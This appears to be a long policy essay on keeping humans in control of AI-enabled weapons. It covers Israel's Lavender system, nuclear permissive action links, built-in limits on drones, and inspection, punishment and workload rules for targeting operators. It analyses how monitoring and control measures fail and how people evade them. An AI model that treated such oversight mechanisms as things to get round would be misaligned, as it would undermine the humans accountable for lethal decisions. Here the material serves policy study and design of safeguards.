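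All of this rests on testimony that outsiders can't fully check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. The sources also don't always agree. One of +972 Magazine's officers said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with a sweeping approval that began in the third week. Kahn and colleagues, who studied the West Point cadets, doubted that reviews had lasted only seconds.

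Little of the later evidence settles the question. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and rough approximations. In September 2026 the Venice film festival gave a special jury prize to *Naza*, a documentary in which Israeli soldiers describe the army's methods. One of its directors, Yuval Abraham, also reported the original Lavender story, so the film isn't independent confirmation. In October, former intelligence staff told the newspaper Haaretz that the army had brought in reservists with no intelligence experience to search for minor targets, according to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*. Inexperienced staff make errors more likely, but an army that assigns them to targeting has chosen to accept that risk.

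The army published a ten-page reply to the film, and Fabian summarised it in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. The army denied ever giving automatic authorisation for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, and said its assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. It also objected that the interviewees had worked in intelligence and saw only the early stages of targeting, while other people planned and approved the strikes. This is a fair point about what the interviewees could know. But according to other accounts, the later stages deal mainly with the weapon and the civilians nearby, so if the analysts didn't establish that a man was a militant, it isn't clear who did.

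The army has also not explained who chose the score at which a person became a target. The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak stressed the importance of this threshold in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Everyone in Gaza has a score, so whoever sets the threshold decides in a single step how many thousands of people the army may attack. An analyst who then reviewed one name carefully would have had no say in that decision.

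### Signals from Washington and London

American and British operators are also learning what their leaders want. In the AI strategy he issued in January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", remained in force, but officers know that the strategy came from their current boss and the directive did not.

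British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One unnamed official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The government doesn't seem to have adopted the change, but British officers may still put less effort into enforcing the requirement if they expect headquarters to abolish it.

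Even those who want the weapons don't all agree. Semafor also quoted a senior American special operations officer, who said troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence only where they intend.

A Pentagon memorandum from the autumn of 2026 on equipment for stopping hostile drones shows how a principal can influence decisions without changing what anyone may decide. According to the department's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials who approve the equipment must treat delay as an operational risk. If they refuse a request, they must send a written explanation to a joint task force. If they do nothing for 30 days, the applicant reports this to the Secretary's office.

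The memorandum is a rule about approvals, not human control, and it leaves the rules for using the equipment in operations unchanged. It also responds to a real problem, since a base has no defense while it waits months for permission. But the announcement mentions no similar requirement to explain an approval in writing, so an official who is unsure has a reason to approve.

The same arrangement would be worrying in a targeting room. Suppose an operator has 90 seconds per target and must spend 30 of them explaining each rejection, but none explaining an approval. Her orders would still leave her free to reject any target, but each rejection would use up a third of the time she has for the next one.

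### When principals disagree

Many commanders answer to several people who want different things. Economists call this common agency, and Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston published the standard analysis in 1986. Each principal offers the agent rewards or threatens penalties to further only its own aims. The agent weighs all of these and does whatever leaves it best off overall, which may not be what the principals would have agreed on together.

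Suppose a legislature requires the minute of video, but the defence minister wants faster strikes. A unit commander has to decide whether his operators will do the check. Dropping it is worth 10 to him, because the minister promotes commanders with high strike totals. If the legislature finds out, he loses 100 at the hearing, but it finds out only one time in 50, so his expected loss is 2 and he drops the check. To change his mind, the legislature would have to discover more than one such decision in ten, or make the hearing more than five times as bad for him.

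The minister also controls most of the evidence, as the Pentagon does in the Minab case. If he cuts the legislature's chance of finding out to one in 500, the commander expects to lose only 0.2. But a legislature has strong powers of its own. In the United States, Congress controls the budget and the Senate confirms senior promotions.

Divided principals can also leave the agent freer than either of them intended. The commander can justify a hasty strike by citing the minister's deadline, and a slow one by citing the legislature's rule. In the 1990s the political scientist Deborah Avant used this idea to explain why the US Army adapted badly to guerrilla war in Vietnam, while the British army adapted better in South Africa and Malaya. American officers could turn to Congress when they disliked what the president wanted, whereas British officers faced a cabinet and parliament that usually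 acted together. The wars were very different, so other explanations are possible. Her argument implies that a united government will get more obedience to its human-control rules, whether those rules are good or bad.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is an example of the American version. A new command of this kind requires authorisation from Congress. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the officials in charge want to discuss with Congress the powers they need by 31 December, choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October. According to their memo, if Congress doesn't pass a law, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

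That may be legal, because the Secretary already has considerable power to delegate. It indicates to officers who join the command which principal intends to set the pace. Vincent reports nothing in the memo about human control, so the memo is evidence that the executive is in a hurry, not that it plans to weaken checks. Congress is considering its own bills on human control, and the dispute with Anthropic added a supplier that wanted a say. A commander in 2027 could have a law, a strategy and a contract that each imply a different amount of checking.

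### The case for relaxing the rules

Officials who want looser rules may still care about civilians. If an enemy's drones can find and attack a platoon within seconds, a force that waits for a person to approve each response will lose soldiers it could have saved. A government has some duty to protect those soldiers, particularly if it conscripted them. Supporters of looser rules also argue that speed can save lives on both sides. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel think tank in Washington, told The Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

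The argument is convincing when seconds matter, as they do against incoming missiles or drones, and the American directive already allows for such defenses. It is much less convincing for Lavender. Many of Lavender's targets were men at home with their families at night, and the army often attacked hours after it last checked who was there. In one case Kingsley describes, seven hours passed between the last check and a strike on a money changer. He had left by then, and the strike killed two women. Five more minutes of review would not have meaningfully delayed an attack like that.

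A separate objection is that longer reviews would have reduced the number of attacks. The army wanted to carry out many attacks, and its analysts had limited time. But that limit doesn't depend on how quickly the enemy reacts, and a government can relax it by training more analysts. Carrying out so many attacks also has military disadvantages. Two officers told Kingsley that heavy use of one-ton bombs had left the air force short of guidance kits by November 2023, so pilots had to drop less accurate, unguided bombs.

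The British official may well be right that adversaries won't keep a human in the loop, but that doesn't prove they gain from leaving one out. An army that attacks whatever its software picks will sometimes waste missiles or kill its own side. Patriot crews killed people on their own side in 2003 even though a person still pressed the button. If the adversary's system is faster and just as accurate, the argument for matching it is strong, but someone has to measure its speed and accuracy first.

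Saving soldiers' lives is the strongest reason to relax a check, and it also explains why so many rules hold only while they are easy to follow. Suppose that dropping the check saves one soldier's life in every 500 strikes, that the software is wrong about one target in ten, and that the check catches half of those mistakes. Dropping it would then mean attacking 25 more people or buildings by mistake over those 500 strikes. Few governments would openly defend that trade, but they have a political reason to accept it, because the soldier's parents vote and can name the minister responsible, while the people harmed by the mistakes are foreigners who may never learn that a check existed.

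A minister who knows she would drop the human check to protect troops under fire could write that exception into the rule in peacetime. The rule would be less strict on paper, but her operators would know that she still expected them to examine a house where nobody was shooting.

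## Limits built into the weapon

An operator can break a minister's rule however carefully she words it. She could instead have engineers change the targeting program so that the approval key doesn't work until the video has played for a minute. The operator then can't approve a target in four seconds, even if he disagrees with the rule and no one is watching him.

### Orders and locks

The commander in the inspection game had to keep inspecting because the operator could always skip the check. A lock takes away that option, so her gain from skipping it, her sense of duty and the size of the penalty no longer matter. Instead of reviewing 410 of every 1,000 recordings, the commander only has to make sure that the lock is on, perhaps once a shift.

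But a lock also stops some strikes that the commander wants. Suppose each of those strikes is worth 20 to him. The inspections that prevented all breaches reduced his payoff by 1.23 per decision, so he does better with the lock if it blocks fewer than about six wanted strikes per 100 decisions. On a night when launchers fire within thirty seconds of appearing, it could block far more.

Bengt Holmström studied principals who can't pay or punish an agent and can only limit which actions he may take. In the standard version of the problem, the more their preferences differ, the fewer actions the principal should allow. The drawback is that the agent can no longer act on what only he knows. For example, a soldier whose video feed is down may have watched the same launcher all morning.

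A lock built into a weapon can enforce only what a machine can detect, and a machine can't detect whether the operator is paying attention. Locks are therefore good at stopping an operator from ignoring the rule requiring human control, but nearly useless at stopping one from approving the weapon's actions without really reviewing them.

### Always and never

Governments have the most experience of such locks with nuclear weapons. Before *Armed Servants*, Feaver described an "always/never" dilemma, in which the weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. These aims conflict because a code that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who didn't receive it in time. In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) write that nuclear states have shifted between the two aims, depending on how urgently they expected to need the weapons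 and how much politicians trusted the military.

They also distinguish authority from ability. An American president has the authority to order a launch but depends on the crew at the missile's controls to fire it, and the crew may not fire without his order. The two-person rule divides the ability to fire, so that nobody can take a critical step alone. Two officers may have to act at the same moment, or each may hold half of a code. According to Lewis and Tertrais, every nuclear-armed country claims to use some form of the rule except North Korea, about which little is known.

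If one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders, two officers picked at random would both be willing only one time in a million. This assumes they decide independently, which is doubtful for two people who spend long shifts together underground. The two-person rule also works only if crews follow it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, wrote that American missile crews regularly broke the rule by sleeping on duty (Blair 2015). By his account, the Air Force knowingly tolerated this shirking in one of the most closely guarded jobs in the armed forces.

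### Locks for the bombs in Europe

By the early 1960s the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, including those of its allies. According to the National Security Archive, President John F. Kennedy wondered whether American control of the weapons assigned to allies complied with the law, and he stopped sending more until there were plans to lock them. The locks, which became known as permissive action links, prevent a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code.

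In June 1962 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons it had assigned to NATO, for American as well as allied forces. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had estimated that this would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. He listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

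- stop a single psychotic person from using a weapon;
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control;
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat;
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks couldn't fully achieve the last of these. He also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready for use as it had been before, but no more tightly controlled.

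The military was unenthusiastic about the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and officials changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links partly to make the locks sound less restrictive. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has researched the locks' history, says many senior generals thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) considers this a misunderstanding, because the real worries were unreliable host countries and bases that the enemy might overrun. But Wiesner's list also included American troops, so the generals weren't entirely wrong. In 1974 the Secretary of Defense found that some tactical weapons still had no locks.

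### The eight zeros

America's Minuteman missiles, which stood in silos at home, had a different kind of lock. It controlled the missile rather than the warhead, so Bellovin (2004) argues in *The secret code is 00000000* that it wasn't strictly a permissive action link. Blair (2004) writes in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, believed the Minuteman locks had been in force in his time. Blair claimed that they had not, and that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it.

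The Air Force denied this, telling Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, the Air Force said that launching a missile takes two separate steps and that the codes are not stored in the launch control centers. Blair replied that this described the system after 1977 and omitted that the system had changed that year.

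Blair supported his claim with Air Force documents. By his account, a manual from 1973 gave all zeros as the code's normal setting, the launch checklist contained no step for entering a code, and no checklist mentioned one until 1978. The official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, records that the command removed the code from the launch centers in 1977. More than one source also told the journalist Eric Schlosser that every Minuteman site had used the same code, according to a passage quoted in Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind ‘Dr. Strangelove’* (2014). Blair may have been one of those sources.

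The Air Force's denial could be literally true, since no crew has ever prepared a Minuteman for a real attack. But Blair's documents are strong evidence that before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to launch. Whatever its digits, a code provides little protection if it is kept in the same room as the people it is meant to restrain.

McNamara was the principal and Strategic Air Command was his agent. He seems to have assumed that the lock worked because it existed, but the command disliked the lock and controlled its setting. According to the command's official history, the eventual change came about because the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. That meant letting one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty, so it needed something to replace the second officer's watch. Bellovin instead credits Blair, who had taken his concerns to Congress. Both may have contributed.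 The change put a working lock in place of a rule about conduct that superiors had failed to enforce.

The crews no longer control the codes. Air Force Global Strike Command, which now runs the missiles, says the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes.

### Equivalents for drones and targeting software

Engineers can build several similar limits into AI-enabled weapons. The last column below is a generalisation, because designs differ.

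| Limit | Non-compliance it can prevent | Military cost | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacking outside the zone a commander approved | Targets escape across the boundary | Mission planners |
| Duration | Attacking after the commander's information is out of date | Less time to find hidden targets | Mission planners |
| Target type | Attacking kinds of object the rule forbids | The weapon ignores new or disguised equipment | Programmers, and staff who update the list of targets |
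| Required confirmation | Attacking with no human approval | Delay, and dependence on a radio link | Designers, or a commander if there is an automatic mode |
| Shutdown when contact is lost | Attacking without supervision | An enemy can stop the weapon by jamming it | Designers, and sometimes a unit's technicians |

Limits set in advance may or may not satisfy a human-control rule, depending on the rule's wording, as the cases from Ukraine showed. They can at least keep a unit within what its superiors approved.

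In CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes that American autonomous weapons attack only classes of target in a stored library and search only a set area for a set time. For example, a Cold War mine called CAPTOR listened for submarines and ignored ships on the surface. The risk of hitting the wrong target was very low because civilians don't travel in submarines and friendly crews knew where the mines were.

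On land the same limits are less reliable. A small missile called LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers or other targets in its library. A square of that size is almost eight miles across, so a bus just outside it could reach the middle in about eight minutes at 30 miles an hour. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because Pentagon leaders worried that a wider or longer search would make mistaken attacks more likely. According to Work, a data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

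Requiring confirmation has a similar drawback when many small weapons attack at once. Work gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armored vehicle within seconds. If a person had to approve each attack, the bomb would need 40 operators. He warns that commanders might respond by using less precise weapons that no one is expected to supervise after release, which could kill more civilians.

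Shutdown on loss of contact raises the always/never dilemma on a small scale. If a drone stops attacking whenever it loses its link, nobody can use it without supervision, but an enemy can defeat it with just a jammer. The common compromise in Ukraine is software that only finishes an attack a pilot has begun. American presidents faced a comparable problem with commanders who might lose touch with Washington in a nuclear war. According to *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), several chose "always" by giving senior officers conditional authority in advance to launch.

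None of these limits helps if the people who set them want the wrong thing. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently searching for propane tanks because someone had trained it to.

### The case for control by design

Some writers would go further and have humans exercise control mainly through the weapon's design. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that a last-minute human veto is least reliable when the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers have to decide whether the white van in front of them is dangerous.

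Suppose that 100 white vans pass and two carry bombs. On a sensitive setting, the software flags both bomb vans and ten innocent ones, while on a stricter setting it flags one bomb van and one innocent one. The right setting depends on how many innocent people a government is prepared to put at risk to stop a bomb. Santoro thinks senior people should make this decision beforehand, through doctrine and law, and engineers should build it into the system. If it is left to operators, the number of innocent families in danger may vary from ten on one shift to one on the next, depending on who is tired or frightened.

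He would still have operators watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unusual pattern of attacks, but they wouldn't second-guess its decision on each van.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, National Defense University researchers Elise Annett and James Giordano share Talbert's worry that software has already narrowed the choice before a person approves a strike. They propose translating the commander's intent into mathematical weights that would apply to everything the software does. Lasting guidance, such as the aim of the mission, would stay in force while the weights strengthened or weakened quick reactions to events. They describe no test of this, and it is hard to see how a weight could express an instruction such as "don't go near the hospital unless they are firing from it".

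In agency terms, the attraction of control by design is that there is less to monitor. A principal can examine one design instead of a thousand approvals a day, and can do it in peacetime. Testers also know the right answers. If they run 3,000 realistic trials without a single wrong attack, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000, because a system that bad would pass all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. (At a thousand targets a day, one in 1,000 could still mean a wrong attack every day.)

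### Designers are agents too

Programme offices and suppliers have interests of their own. A programme manager's superiors judge her by whether the weapon arrives on time and within budget, and the supplier gets paid when the military accepts it. Both know more about the weapon's faults than the officials who approve it. A supplier could choose easy test conditions, or describe a target library as complete when it isn't, and few generals could tell.

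The Patriot's designers chose the overly broad missile criteria that led a crew to shoot down the British Tornado, and the crew had no part in that decision.

Defenders of control by design can reply that designers are at least easier to supervise than operators, because there are fewer of them, they leave drawings and test results, and they don't work under fire. Senior officials do sometimes reject a weapon that works, as they did with LOCAAS. Santoro adds that armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and could judge engineers and procurement officers the same way. An engineer who followed the accepted procedures would then be less culpable than one who ignored a known fault.

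This is a fair reply, but it depends on someone competent doing the checking, which the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office make less likely. LOCAAS was also easier to refuse than a weapon that troops under fire are asking for. The Minuteman case is discouraging too. It involved only one type of missile and one command, yet a defence secretary famous for his attention to detail didn't know that the lock did nothing.

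### When the limits don't fit

Even honest designers can't foresee everything. A commander might allow a weapon to attack only army trucks, only around an abandoned factory and only for the next hour. If a convoy of families fleeing in trucks the army left behind shelters in the factory yard during that hour, the weapon could kill them without breaking any of these limits.

Santoro answers that novelty is a problem for people too. He asks why one exhausted operator would do better in a situation too unusual for a system trained on huge amounts of data. Sometimes she would, because she can use information that the designers didn't think to include, such as a radio report that refugees are on the road.

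In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp describe a Soviet officer whose computer showed incoming American missiles and gave the alert its highest reliability rating. He correctly judged the alarm false and didn't report it. But people tell this story because he was right. The crew of the Vincennes also rejected their system's data, and they killed 290 people. Two cases can't show which kind of mistake is more common.

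The better reply to Santoro is that an operator only has to notice that something is odd and stop the attack, which doesn't require outperforming the system. Jensen and Sharp want states to build in ways for people to take back control, and argue that no responsible commander wants a weapon that can't be turned off. They expect operators to hesitate, because the more accurate a system is, the more its operators will doubt their own judgment. They would punish unjustified interventions but not reasonable ones that turn out badly. Even that could make operators more hesitant, since they can't be sure beforehand whether an intervention will be judged unjustified.

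An operator who can widen the box in an emergency can also do so to get around the limit, for example when he is behind on his targets. Designers could prevent this by letting anyone in the unit stop an attack or shrink the box, but only someone outside the unit enlarge it. This has little downside when the danger is a wrong attack. It is much riskier for a ship under missile attack, where stopping the weapon by mistake could get the crew killed. These controls also don't help once jamming has cut the link, unless the drone stops by itself.

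### Warheads and cheap drones

A nuclear warhead is about the easiest weapon to lock. A country has at most a few thousand of them, specialists guard them in known places, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Soldiers therefore don't notice from day to day if a lock makes the weapon slightly less convenient. By contrast, Ukraine alone builds millions of drones a year, and crews lose them constantly. When a limit makes a drone miss its target, the pilot sees the miss while friends are under fire, so pilots feel pressure to remove the limit every time they fly.

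A soldier may also be able to remove a built-in limit. Soldiers on both sides adapt drones in workshops near the front, swapping radios, cameras and software within days of a change in enemy jamming. These quick changes keep the drones useful, and sealing the drones against tampering would slow this work. Permissive action links, by contrast, sit inside a tamper-resistant barrier in nuclear weapons that soldiers in the field are not supposed to open. Even so, Wiesner's programme had no lock ready for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon for troops near the front line. He called it a particularly difficult problem because of its size and where the army might deploy it, and small drones raise the same two difficulties.

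The locks also differ in what they have to check. A permissive action link only has to compare one code with another, so it works equally well in fog or in unforeseen situations. A limit on target type requires software that can recognise a truck, usually the same software whose mistakes the limit is supposed to contain. Limits on time are closer to the nuclear lock, since a clock is hard to tamper with. Limits on area fall somewhere between, because a drone has to determine its position and jammers can falsify satellite navigation signals.

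The precedent fits large missiles better than small drones, and it may fit decision-support software best of all. A system like Maven runs on networks that a headquarters controls, so one update can change the approval screen for every operator, and a unit commander cannot change it back himself. But he can still ask headquarters to turn off the delay, and he probably will after a night when his unit misses launchers.

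## Inspection, punishment, rewards and contracts

A lock that disables the approval key for a minute can't make an operator use that minute to check the target. Whether she does depends on who examines her work afterwards, how many targets she has to get through, and what her superiors punish and reward. Nobody seems to have published a field test of these arrangements in AI-enabled targeting, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as airport security and nursing.

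### Inspecting a fixed share of decisions

In the inspection game, the unit commander prevented every breach by committing to replay 41% of the recordings. He would struggle to keep that up on a busy night, so it makes sense to give the job to people he can't order to stop. A team under the defence department's inspector general could replay randomly chosen recordings, at a rate fixed for the year, and report to someone outside the unit. Operators would then have a reason to do the check even if their own commander didn't care whether they did.

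Inspections needn't take long. If replaying a recording takes two minutes, one inspector can replay 410 recordings in about 14 hours. A bigger problem is the game's assumption that a replay always reveals a skipped check. If the operator lets the video play while she looks elsewhere, inspectors might recognise only half of her skipped checks. Her expected loss from an inspection would then fall from 20 to 10, so the team would have to replay more than 80% of recordings to outweigh the 8 she gains by skipping. If inspectors recognise fewer than 40%, even replaying every recording won't deter her.

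Planted false targets help catch operators who approve targets without looking. Software at many airports adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. A targeting program could do the same, provided that no planted target could reach a weapon. If 2% of targets are planted and an operator approves forty an hour without looking, the chance that she approves no planted targets in an eight-hour shift is 0.98³²⁰, or about 0.2%.

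Planted targets are better at finding careless operators than at deterring them. An operator who skips a check gains 8 and has only a 2% chance of being caught, so under the game's penalty her expected loss is just 0.4. To deter her, the penalty would have to be twenty times as heavy, which might mean losing her post.

False targets also help operators who are trying to do the job properly. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to find objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. An operator whose software is nearly always right is in the same position as volunteers looking for the rare objects. More false targets, with prompt feedback, should keep her alert and remind her that the software can be wrong.

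Inspection can still fail. In 2015 the American press reported that undercover government investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests, even though the screeners' agency ran its own tests. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of nuclear missile officers in Montana had cheated on their monthly tests. Most could have passed honestly, but commanders used near-perfect scores to decide promotions. If operators' careers depend on catching planted targets, they will tell each other what those targets look like.

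Inspectors also can't make anyone act on what they find. When the commander in the game punished only one discovered breach in ten, no inspection rate was high enough to deter breaches. The findings have to reach somebody willing to punish a breach. A minister who would rather not know can cut the inspectors' staff, as the Pentagon has done with several of its oversight offices.

### Limits on workload

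An operator who skips the check can finish a target in four seconds and start on the next one, and that speed is much of what she gains. A cap on approvals removes most of that gain. If each person may approve only twelve targets an hour, an operator who rushes gets more rest but can't approve more than twelve. A staffing floor, which requires a minimum number of trained reviewers on duty, gives more time to operators who want to check but can't keep up. Both rules are easy to monitor because inspectors can count the names and approvals in a log.

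At twelve an hour, 1,000 targets take about 83 hours of work, so finishing them in a day requires three or four people on duty at all times. A large headquarters can staff that. A small one under rocket fire may face sixty launchers with two operators, who could approve only 24 in the first hour under the cap. The rule could exempt launchers that are firing, but that would give commanders a reason to describe more targets as firing.

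The closest good evidence comes from hospitals. In 2004 California began requiring hospitals to have a minimum number of nurses per patient. Linda Aiken and her colleagues later compared its hospitals with those in other states, and estimated that the same ratios would have reduced deaths among surgical patients by about 14% in New Jersey and 11% in Pennsylvania. The states differ in other ways, so the true effect may be smaller. The comparison with military operators is also limited, because nurses generally want to look at their patients, while a bored operator given five minutes per target can spend most of that time on her phone.

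A commander can also meet the required number of reviewers with inexperienced people, like the reservists whom the Israeli army reportedly assigned to targeting. Or he can count a compound of ten buildings as a single target. The rule therefore has to define "trained reviewer" and "target" as well as set the numbers.

### Lawyers whom the commander does not rate

American law forbids officials to interfere with the independent advice of military lawyers, but a commander or a senior officer on his staff often helps write his chief lawyer's annual evaluation. A lawyer who objects to a strike may therefore put her career at risk. That risk would be smaller if senior lawyers elsewhere wrote the evaluation. This reform would cost little money, but commanders might see her as an outsider and consult her later or tell her less.

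It mainly addresses opposed professional interests. A lawyer can't judge how well a target was reviewed from a ten-line summary that doesn't show whether anyone watched the video. She can ask who looked, at what and for how long, but only for a small share of a thousand targets.

Israel's military lawyers already answer to the Military Advocate General and not to the commanders they advise. This didn't prevent the practices that intelligence officers described in the dispute over Lavender, possibly because a lawyer who approves a general permission doesn't see every name analysts then apply it to. Even when lawyers are independent of commanders, a minister can replace the senior ones, as Hegseth did.

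### What a commander must have known and done

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes his subordinates committed. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires that he had effective control over them and knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish the crimes, or to report them for investigation.

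The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court, and American judges have sometimes required more to convict a commander. At the court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the judge told the jurors they could convict him only if he had actually known what his men were doing, and they acquitted him.

The difference affects whether a commander wants to inspect his operators. If judges convict only commanders who knew, a recording he has watched can be evidence against him, so he is safer not watching it. If they also convict those who should have known, ignorance no longer protects him. In the inspection game, a commander who gained 2 from finding a breach and lost 3 by inspecting never inspected, so the operator skipped every check. If the fear of prosecution raises the value of finding a breach to 15, he starts inspecting and the breach rate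 falls to 3/15, or 20%.

However, there has to be a crime, and skipping a minute of video isn't a war crime. An honest mistake about a bakery van usually isn't one either. Convictions are hard to get even after terrible crimes. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of failing to control troops he had sent to the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges hadn't properly considered the limits on what he could do from another country.

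Ordinary military discipline is better suited to punishing nominal review. A service could require every commander to keep recordings, check a sample, report breaches and act on the breaches, and it could treat failure to do so as dereliction of duty even if nobody died. The commander would know what he had to do, and a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that he wanted civilians to die. But senior officers decide whether to charge him, and they may not want to. A president can also pardon him. In 2019 Trump pardoned two Army officers, one convicted of murder and the other awaiting trial for it.

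### Credit for a justified refusal

Armies could also reward operators for refusing targets when they have good reason. The drone crew in the earlier example earned 12 points per hit, and one in 20 of its targets was false. It averaged 136.8 points an hour without checks and 114 with them. With ten careful checks an hour, the crew would find one false target every two hours. If points were all the crew cared about, each correct refusal would have to earn about 46 points, almost four times as much as a hit, to make up the difference.

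But that crew also valued each check at 2 points for its own sake, or 20 points an hour. The remaining gap is only 2.8 points an hour, and a reward of 6 points per correct refusal would more than close it. A modest reward could therefore work well in a unit that already takes the rule fairly seriously.

It is hard to prove that a refusal was justified. A hit produces a video of an explosion, but a refusal may produce only a video of a truck driving away. If officials credit every refusal, crews will refuse valid targets to collect the points. Planted targets avoid this problem. For other targets, two reviewers from another unit could use the recording to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, given what the crew could see at the time. They should credit a reasonable refusal even if the truck later turns out to belong to the enemy.

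Officers care more about promotion than about points. Promotion boards could see inspection results beside strike totals, along with examples of strikes an officer called off and why. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis also suggests the simpler reform of no longer basing rewards on the number of strikes. The army might then carry out fewer strikes and lose some it wanted.

### Deveraux's rules for using autonomous weapons

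Before a mission, commanders also need to know what a human-control rule requires of them. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College's research institute, Deveraux (2026) argues that Directive 3000.09 explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved for development but gives little guidance on using one. He proposes principles under four headings: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

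Suppose a commander wants to send autonomous munitions into a valley to hunt rocket launchers. Certification requires his planners to complete a course on such weapons and have the qualification on their records. The Army's artillery or aviation center could run the training. The commander has authority to launch once certified staff have finished planning a lawful attack, which counts as exercising appropriate judgment. Deveraux warns against reserving this decision for unnecessarily senior officers. Restrictions limit the types of target and the situations in which the commander may use the weapon, and his staff must use a checklist to set further limits for this valley. For accountability, the unit reports any unintended attack, organisations outside it learn of the investigation, and the lessons go into a database like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation accidents.

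This would improve on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", since a commander would know which steps to take and an inspector could check whether he took them. The course could also reduce over-trust if it taught how the weapons fail. But nearly all the judgment would happen during planning, so a staff that copied yesterday's checklist would be reviewing the attack in name only. And an unexamined attack that happened to hit a launcher would not count as an accident, so nobody would report it.

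In American military aviation, safety investigators promise some witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them, which encourages people to talk. Separate investigators collect evidence for punishment. A targeting database would need the same separation, or operators would have good reason not to report near misses. The artillery and aviation centers are not ideal investigators, because they also train people to use weapons and would probably like the AI weapons to succeed.

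### A legal minimum of five seconds

A legislature could instead set a minimum that commanders cannot reinterpret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Operational commanders could waive the requirement, and it wouldn't apply to defensive systems that have to react faster. ARI argues that without a few seconds to think, a supervisor can only rubber-stamp what the machine does. The law would also make human decisions the default and allow full autonomy only as an exception for particular missions.

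Five seconds is very little time. One person could approve 720 targets an hour and get through 1,000 in about 83 minutes. The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would have taken four times the minimum. But software can enforce a number and an auditor can check it, which is hard to do with the word "appropriate". The law would at least rule out systems that leave a person no time to intervene.

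The waiver is the weak point because the commanders who can use it are those under the most pressure to do so. Congress could make each waiver expire after a day and require an automatic report to its armed services committees.

ARI's other proposal may do more to reduce over-trust. Before signing a contract, a supplier would have to document its system's training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses, and show that it met standards for robustness and human oversight. An operator who knows that her software confuses farm trucks with army trucks can check for that mistake. ARI wants Congress to act soon, because restrictions are harder to add once programs have supporters and units depend on them.

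### Where the bills stand

No bill on human control of military AI seems to have become law by early December 2026. The proposal that has advanced furthest is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill, which the committee finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This requirement goes further than Directive 3000.09 because it covers what operators do as well as how engineers design the weapon.

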